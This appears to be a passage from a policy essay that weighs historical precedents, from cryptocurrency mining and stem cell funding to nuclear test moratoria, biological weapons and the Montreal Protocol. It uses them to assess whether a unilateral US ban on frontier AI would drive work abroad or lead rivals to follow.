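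The miners' experience in Kazakhstan also suggests that a country that welcomes an industry may later turn against it. After power cuts, the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones, and by mid-2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries. Leaving would be harder for the owner of an AI data centre than for a miner, who can take the machines along, because the owner would have to abandon the building and its power supply.

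Philpot describes a different problem in Venezuela, where mining grew by about 20 per cent in one quarter of 2026 despite a total ban. Most of the miners work for the state, which enforces the ban against private operators. A military exemption from an American AI ban could have a similar result.

### Embryonic stem cells in the United States

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed. They could still use private or state money for any line, so the policy was much milder than a ban.

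*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited the field's early work. It compared citations to 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells with citations to 51 on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. If citations by American scientists fell relative to those by foreign scientists in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

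American stem cell research was 35–40 per cent below the level the comparison predicted. The shortfall fell from 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 to 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 Furman and colleagues no longer found a statistically clear gap. The decline began in 2001, too early for the August announcement to explain all of it. Uncertainty after Bush's election may have discouraged some projects.

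Universities that could raise their own money recovered best. Output at the top 25 fell by about a third on average but had almost fully recovered by the end of the period, while output at other American institutions fell by 46 per cent and recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. Other scientists worked with colleagues abroad. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell much further.

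*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall loss across the whole decade. Americans contributed to 34 per cent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as in RNA interference. That result is compatible with a deep early fall, because only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years. State governments were also funding the research by then, with $250 million in 2007 alone, and research became concentrated in the states that paid for it.

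Vakili and colleagues also identified ten countries with stricter limits, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Law or prevailing norms constrained the research there, and it was typically illegal. These countries produced 28 per cent of papers on other kinds of stem cell but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. The restrictions apparently prevented more than half of the embryonic research these countries would otherwise have done. The field still grew quickly, because scientists in Britain, Israel, Singapore and other permissive countries did more of the work.

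American restraint also encouraged some competitors. In interviews for a doctoral thesis that Vakili and colleagues cite, people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said it gave them a real chance in the field. Opponents of an AI ban fear that Beijing would respond the same way.

Stem cell researchers could replace federal money because their work was cheap by AI standards. Harvard's $50 million would pay for about 1 per cent of a 110-megawatt AI training site. They also needed no equipment that the US government controlled, and it did not try to stop them from working abroad. The field's recovery is better evidence about theoretical AI research than about large training runs.

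### Genetic engineering in West Germany

German drug companies faced protests, slow permits and eventually a court order. Hoechst, a chemical and pharmaceutical company in Frankfurt, planned to make human insulin with genetically engineered bacteria. In 1985 the Green Party joined the state government in Hesse and blocked building permits for the plant, at least temporarily, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011). Williams's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire In Germany* reports that officials later approved the second stage of the $40 million project, then delayed it after several hundred citizens objected.

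In November 1989 a West German court stopped construction of Hoechst's plant for making insulin from engineered bacteria, ruling that parliament had never specifically allowed plants of this kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. Parliament passed a genetic engineering law the following year, but Hoechst did not get approval to build and operate its full plant until 1994, as The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994) reported. Production began in 1998. The American company Eli Lilly had been selling insulin made this way since 1982.

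German companies had started moving before the court ruled. Hoechst decided in 1988 to make its future biotechnology investments abroad, and Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California. BASF agreed in February 1989 to buy a site in Worcester, Massachusetts, and spent $84 million on a research centre there. Leff reported in BioWorld that the centre would open with about 230 staff. Most of a decade passed between the first permit disputes and the centre's opening.

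*From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) studied six companies that made up 80 per cent of the research-intensive part of the German drug industry. According to Kellogg Insight's summary, the companies most likely to cut back or move were those with other large businesses, such as chemicals, where managers could invest in something less controversial. Two companies that concentrated on drugs, Boehringer Ingelheim and Boehringer Mannheim, kept investing and did better. A drawback of moving was that it separated biotechnology researchers from the colleagues who developed and sold medicines.

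If AI companies behaved similarly, Google and Meta might fall back on advertising under a ban, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have more reason to fight it or leave. But the German drug companies that stayed could continue their work, if slowly, while an AI company that stayed under an outright ban could not.

Regulation was probably not the only reason for the German move. *Shareholder value, management culture and production regimes* attributes the drug companies' long withdrawal from German research to more favourable American institutions. German companies also wanted access to American scientists, regardless of regulation in Hesse. In 1981, well before the worst of the disputes there, Hoechst agreed to fund a new molecular biology department at Massachusetts General Hospital.

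In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, in south-west Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina, and stop developing crops solely for Europe. It kept research sites in Berlin and Ghent. The company had waited 13 years for the European Union to approve a genetically modified potato, and few farmers planted it once it was approved. The European Union had not banned genetically modified crops outright, so BASF was leaving a poor market as well as a difficult regulator.

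Hoechst's insulin business stayed in Frankfurt. About 4,000 people now work directly or indirectly on insulin at the old Hoechst site, and the current owner, Sanofi, plans to spend €1.3 billion on a new plant there by 2029, according to CHEManager's *Sanofi investiert in hochmoderne Insulinproduktionsanlage in Frankfurt* (2024).

Like an AI data centre, the insulin plant was large, expensive and easy for officials to find. But its equipment was not especially scarce, and the German government made no serious effort to keep companies from investing abroad.

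### American encryption and satellites

Export controls can move work abroad even if no company leaves, because foreign customers look for another supplier. In the 1990s American companies could freely export encryption software only if it used short keys, usually limited to 40 bits for much of the decade. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and an attacker with enough computers could try them all. Americans could buy software at home with 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

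*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. More countries were entering the market, and growth was especially fast in products for securing email and private networks. Some American work also moved abroad. In 1999 the American company RSA opened an Australian subsidiary, where local programmers could write strong encryption outside the reach of US export law.

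The government announced looser rules in September 1999, and they took effect on 14 January 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The government still reviewed products before sale.

The survey shows that the controls had not stopped people abroad from getting strong encryption. It doesn't show how many of the 805 products existed because of the controls, since the growth of the internet would have created demand for them anyway. A few good programmers with ordinary computers could write encryption software, so the case is a poor guide to large training runs, though it is more relevant to training methods and model weights.

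Satellites are closer to frontier AI in cost and visibility. In 1999, after a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, Congress moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department, whose arms export rules, known as ITAR, are stricter, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough For U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

A study soon found that the American share of the world satellite market had dropped by 30 percentage points in 2000 to a record low of 45 per cent, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. But the comparison involved very few satellites. According to TerraDaily, it was based on 13 orders for Californian manufacturers and 16 for European ones, which matches the 45 per cent figure. If three customers had chosen California instead of Europe, the share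 would have been 55 per cent.

American companies' share of the market also fell when measured over several years, from 63 per cent between 1996 and 1998 to a smaller share between 2002 and 2005, according to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*. The controls were only one possible cause. European manufacturers were becoming more competitive, and the whole market shrank in 1999. It might be impossible to say how much of the loss the new rules caused, according to Via Satellite (2000).

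The evidence is clearest for Chinese customers. The Space Review found that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American controls since the change. Chinese operators instead ordered at least six from European and Israeli companies, which cost the American economy between $1.5 billion and $3 billion. China also developed its own satellite and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

European companies advertised satellites as free of American parts, and therefore not subject to American rules. Thales Alenia Space built one that China launched in 2007, eight years after the change. But some of these satellites did contain American electronics, supplied by Aeroflex without the right licences. In 2013 Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle the matter with the State Department.

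American satellite makers kept their factories where they were but lost some customers. The export clause in S. 4214 could also lead American chip companies to lose customers. Replacing Nvidia would take longer than replacing an American satellite maker, because Europe already had experienced satellite manufacturers in 1999. But William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, told Via Satellite in 2011 that the lost satellite business was gone for good, so lifting controls after a temporary AI ban might not bring customers back.

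### Embryo editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He has since returned to research on embryo editing, according to Gizmodo, which describes his experiment as the only documented case of edited embryos carried to term.

American law prevents the birth of gene-edited babies indirectly. Since 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider any trial that would use edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Congress has to renew this restriction each year. Many other countries ban the practice outright.

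In 2025 reporters said that three American start-ups interested in embryo editing were considering work abroad. Bootstrap Bio might begin trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to a Bloomberg report discussed in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Manhattan Genomics was also planning tests in Honduras and that Preventive was looking at the United Arab Emirates. Preventive denied the report and said it was doing only pre-clinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

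These reports are evidence that the companies intended to leave, and none of the three had much staff or equipment to move. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026, its co-founder said on X (Undark, 2026).

Embryo editing is much cheaper and much easier to hide than frontier AI. Preventive's founder has estimated the cost at about $5,000 per embryo, and a small laboratory can do the work with widely available tools. The public learned of He's experiment only after the twins were born. The United States has done little to stop a company from trying the procedure in a permissive country. If low cost and weak controls on moving work abroad were enough to defeat a ban, there should have been many more cases by now.

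The prospect of prison, the disapproval of other scientists and the danger of harming a child may have helped hold people back. Demand is also small, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. Frontier AI has more than a billion users, and its investors expect large profits, so its developers would have much stronger reasons to get around a ban.

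### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases with frontier AI on the features that affect how easily work can move.

| Technology | Cost of entry | Scarce equipment | Visibility | Did the state try to stop exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | Thousands of dollars | Specialised chips, freely sold | High for large sites, low for small ones | No |
| Stem cells | Millions | Little | High, because scientists publish | No |
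| German genetic engineering | Tens of millions | Little | High | No |
| Encryption | A few programmers' salaries | None | Low | Controlled exports, but allowed foreign subsidiaries |
| Satellites | Hundreds of millions | Some American parts | High | Controlled exports; the makers stayed |
| Embryo editing | Thousands per embryo | None | Low until a birth | Hardly |
| Frontier AI | Billions | The best chips, under export control | High near the frontier | Probably would, if the president supported the ban |

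These cases mainly show what happens when a state restricts an activity at home and lets the people involved go elsewhere. No government froze a departing company's bank accounts or cut off its essential equipment, which Redwood Research expects Washington to do to an AI company. People moved within months when they could ship their equipment, but took years when they had to build laboratories and factories, and much of that work stayed behind.

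Much of China's cryptocurrency mining and Germany's biotechnology moved to the United States, which had space, investors and, for the drug companies, the best universities. An American ban on frontier AI would rule out the country that has most often taken in work banned elsewhere, and the remaining hosts could offer only a fraction of its chips and capital.

These cases are well known because the work moved, so they make bans look easier to escape than they are. A cryptocurrency miner who ships machines to Texas makes news and shows up in data, but a scientist who drops a forbidden project usually does neither. Dozens of countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a verified cloned baby, yet few researchers have studied what would-be cloners did instead. Arguments about offshoring also rarely mention the weapons and pollutants that states have given up.

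Hidden violations can make a ban look successful when it has only made the work harder to count. For two months, Cambridge's figures showed no Bitcoin mining in China, although thousands of machines were probably still running there. The share of famous bans that failed therefore cannot serve as an estimate of the chance that an AI ban would fail.

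## Past cases of one state giving up a dangerous technology first

Commercial bans are evidence of where companies and scientists go. To judge how a rival government might respond, it is better to look at cases where one state gave up a weapon, a pollutant or a line of research while others could still continue.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and committed the United States to destroying its stocks and limiting its research to defence, whatever the Soviet Union did. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon hoped other nations would follow, although only Canada had backed a British draft treaty banning the weapons at the time.

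The United States had reasons to give up biological weapons whether or not it trusted the Soviet Union. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council reported that biological agents spread unpredictably and that stocks decayed and needed replacing. They also reported that a biological counterattack would come too late to matter and that the weapons would add little in a nuclear war. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", and every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research. The United States could risk being wrong about Soviet intentions because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

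The weapons were also cheap, and the staff thought that almost any industrial country could make them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the administration, argued that poorer countries would learn from American research how to build a weapon of mass destruction. The United States was already ahead in expensive weapons, so it had good reason to discourage other countries from building cheap ones.

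The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons. It dropped that demand in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon had promised in a written statement in 1969 to seek "necessary safeguards" in the British draft, but the final treaty did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

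At about the same time, the Soviet government secretly decided to build a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

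Nixon's decision probably did not cause this expansion. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, and Zilinskas argues that its biologists, who had fallen behind the West, used military arguments to get support for genetic engineering. But American conduct may have made matters worse. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, the United States ran a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s to suggest falsely that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Soviet leaders may already have believed that the Americans were cheating, and no inspector could show them otherwise.

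The United States also kept helping the Soviet Union after ending its own programme. In the 1970s it declassified many of the programme's documents, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design described in them.

Because there were no inspections, the outside world knew little about the Soviet programme for 17 years. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson found this plausible until he led an investigation there in the 1990s. The scale of the programme became clear only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but later Russian officials denied it. In April 2025 the American government was still accusing Russia of running an offensive programme, according to The Washington Times (2025).

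Inspectors might not have found everything, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. But American and British officials who visited four suspected sites in January 1991, using information from the first defector, found equipment that was hard to explain as civilian. Regular visits would at least have made the programme riskier to run.

The American decision looks defensible even with hindsight. The United States gave up weapons it did not expect to use, and Soviet cheating did not change the nuclear balance. An American government could reason the same way about superintelligence only if it believed it could deter or defend against a rival that had built it.

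### The nuclear test halt of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing on 31 March 1958, just after completing a large series of tests. The United States and Britain, which were about to begin their own, went ahead. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. All three countries then stopped in early November, soon after talks on a treaty opened in Geneva.

This joint halt rested on separate promises, with no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which had made no promise to halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history,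 equal to about 50 million tons of TNT.

The Soviet Union had clearly prepared while the halt was still in force. The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks, but did not begin a major series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. President Kennedy said that March that the country had learned never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium". A country that intends to restart if its rival does must therefore keep its staff and equipment ready.

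Detection was part of the problem. In 1958 experts from both sides designed a network of about 180 monitoring stations that could identify explosions down to roughly five kilotons. New American data soon suggested that underground tests would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. Physicists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like one kiloton. The Americans wanted inspections inside the Soviet Union to settle doubtful cases, but the two governments never agreed on how many.

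In 1963, negotiators banned only the nuclear tests they could already monitor from outside the testing country. The Partial Test Ban Treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing legal. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares today's AI competition with that era's nuclear race and calls for a similar turn to arms control. An AI treaty that followed the 1963 example would limit the largest training runs and leave smaller ones and research unrestricted.

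### The American halt since 1992

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing before the United States did. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev first halted tests unilaterally in August 1985, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Its last test was in October 1990. Gorbachev announced another moratorium a year later, and France followed in April 1992. The United States conducted its last test on 23 September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Bill Clinton extended.

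China kept testing nuclear weapons until July 1996, and France broke its own moratorium with six tests in 1995 and 1996. Both then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in September 1996.

A 1992 US law resembles the conditional AI bans that some people now propose. It prohibited American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which allowed the United States to resume but did not require it to. The United States chose not to, and has kept to that decision even though North Korea has tested six times since 2006.

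Better monitoring helps explain why the halt in nuclear testing has lasted so much longer than the one that ended in 1961. The treaty's network has more than 300 stations and laboratories, and detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton. Any test large enough to prove a powerful new design would be very hard to hide.

Second, the leading countries had less to gain from more tests than the countries behind them, which were less willing to stop. By 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, and it could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union had conducted fewer than half as many tests as the United States when it resumed testing in 1961. In the 1990s China continued testing the longest. It had tested far less than either superpower and was still developing smaller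 warheads.

Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports the other side of the argument, that renewed American testing would give other countries a chance to catch up. A halt protects the leader's advantage as long as its rivals also stop. An American AI ban that China ignored would instead erode the American advantage.

The American halt to nuclear testing still held in October 2026, but it was under strain. A year earlier, President Trump had ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and that later statements from his officials did not settle the matter. The test-ban treaty has 188 signatures but has never formally taken effect, because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, have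 not done so. Inspectors therefore cannot demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice.

That gap matters because the American government now accuses China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, notes that the seismic data are inconclusive and that nobody has independently confirmed the accusation. The NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, believes China muffled the explosion in an underground chamber, the method that worried negotiators in 1959. On 30 September the agency set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect such tests. A few days later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that Washington was seeking mutual visits to nuclear sites.

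An undetected test of this size would give China little military advantage, but suspicion alone has endangered a halt that has lasted 34 years. An AI agreement could face the same problem if governments suspected each other of small training runs that they could not confirm or rule out.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when spray cans accounted for about half of its CFC use. Companies could switch to other propellants cheaply.

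Canada, Sweden and Norway imposed similar bans. The European Community, which had large producers of its own, agreed in 1980 only to cut aerosol use by 30 per cent and to cap production capacity well above what its factories were making. World production fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, had been looking for substitutes, but largely stopped around 1980 because it saw no market for a more expensive product.

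In September 1986 the main American industry association changed its position and came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, and DuPont soon followed. An environmental group had sued to make the government regulate the remaining uses, and bills in Congress would have regulated them too. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that companies feared a second round of rules that would bind them but not their European competitors. A worldwide rule would also create customers for the substitutes that DuPont thought it could develop in about five years.

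The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. China and India joined soon afterwards.

The 1978 US ban on CFC aerosols did not bring about the Montreal Protocol by itself. It removed the easiest uses, and the treaty came nine years later, after new evidence that included the 1985 discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The prospect of further domestic law led CFC producers to support international controls. An American AI ban might likewise lead OpenAI and Google to lobby for a worldwide one, since they would gain nothing from their Chinese competitors' freedom. But they could also lobby for repeal, which would be more attractive to a company with no substitute product to sell.

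Air measurements revealed the Montreal Protocol's best-known violation. All members were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down, and global emissions were about a quarter lower in 2019 than in 2018.

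Scientists could detect these factories' emissions from outside China because the gas drifts across borders and stays in the air for decades. Even so, the violations went on for about five years before anyone reported them. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

### Research on dangerous viruses

In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later allowed about ten of them to resume. The research remained legal, so scientists could still do it with money from other sources. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of proposed experiments.

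Nobody has shown that the American funding pause caused other countries to stop or expand their own research. It did affect some foreign scientists who relied on American money, including those at a Dutch laboratory known for making bird flu spread between ferrets. China already had its own research on hybrid flu viruses and could fund it itself.

It was also unclear which experiments the rule covered. An American grant supported research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology throughout the pause, because the NIH decided in 2016 that the rule did not cover the planned experiments. Scientists still argue over whether that decision was right.

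An earlier pause was international from the start. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers from several countries agreed to suspend experiments on more contagious forms of bird flu for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. It worked because only a few laboratories did this research and their leaders knew one another. In May 2025, Trump ordered a new pause in American funding for dangerous virus research and an end to funding for such research in China. Neither measure applied to Chinese laboratories with their own funding.

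### How common is restraint?

These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to collect others, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), by its co-founder Katja Grace, gives an early list that includes human cloning, nuclear power, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Grace also cites a vaccine against strep A bacteria. American regulators blocked human trials of it from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year.

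Grace wanted to show that people do not always build a technology just because they can profit from it, and a few good examples are enough for that. To estimate how often restraint succeeds, researchers would instead need to take a list of dangerous and valuable technologies drawn up in, say, 1970, before anyone knew which of them states would give up, and count the outcomes.

A list of abandoned technologies compiled afterwards can mislead. It omits some because nobody built enough of them to attract attention, and it includes others whose real problem was cost. Nuclear power, for instance, stalled in the United States partly because plants became so expensive, while France built dozens of reactors in the same period.

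Hindsight also makes it hard to judge how tempting a technology was. Soviet leaders spent a great deal on biological weapons, which now look like something a sensible state would readily give up. If states had developed human cloning or geoengineering, historians might now consider them irresistible. An apparent success can also hide violations, as it did with Bitcoin mining in China. In 1988 a careful researcher would have listed biological weapons as a technology that both superpowers had renounced, although the Soviet programme was continuing in secret.

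In most of the examples, states also had less to gain from the technology than they would from frontier AI. Barnett and Scher had the same reservation about past agreements. The lists therefore show that restraint is possible, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how likely it is to work for AI.

### When rivals followed, cheated or carried on

| First to stop | What others did | Could outsiders check? |
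|---|---|---|
| United States, biological weapons, 1969 | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | No |
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, March 1958 | The United States and Britain finished a test series, then joined a halt that lasted until 1961 | Only for larger tests |
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1985 | The United States carried on | Yes, except for small tests |
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1990 | France and the United States stopped in 1992, and China in 1996 | Yes, except for very small tests |
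| United States, CFC aerosols, 1978 | A few countries followed, and most others joined a treaty after 1987 | Yes, but slowly |
| United States, virus research funding, 2014 | No clear change | Hardly |

Rivals generally followed once they had little left to gain from continuing, or once joining benefited them. China stopped nuclear testing after it had finished the tests it most wanted. It gave up CFCs when the Montreal Protocol offered money and access to trade. The first country's example was not enough on its own in either case.

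The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty when it could get the benefits of signing with little risk of being caught. The Chinese foam makers also cheated, on a smaller scale and against their own government's rules, and stopped once outsiders found them. States openly kept testing nuclear weapons when they were behind, as China was in the 1990s, or about to begin valuable tests, as the United States was in 1958.

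Frontier AI has several features that discouraged restraint in these cases. China is behind, and further development would be extremely valuable to it. A very large training run might be about as easy to detect as a large nuclear test, but small runs and research would be harder to detect, more like work on biological weapons. Access to American chips would be the nearest equivalent to the money and trade that the Montreal Protocol offered.

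Another difficulty is that international agreements have come years after one country acted first. The biological weapons treaty opened for signature about two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. The treaty banning all nuclear tests came nearly six years after the last Soviet test, and the Montreal Protocol came nine years after the American aerosol ban. If China could catch up with a halted United States in eight or nine months, negotiators would have to work several times faster than in any of these cases to reach an agreement before the United States lost its lead.
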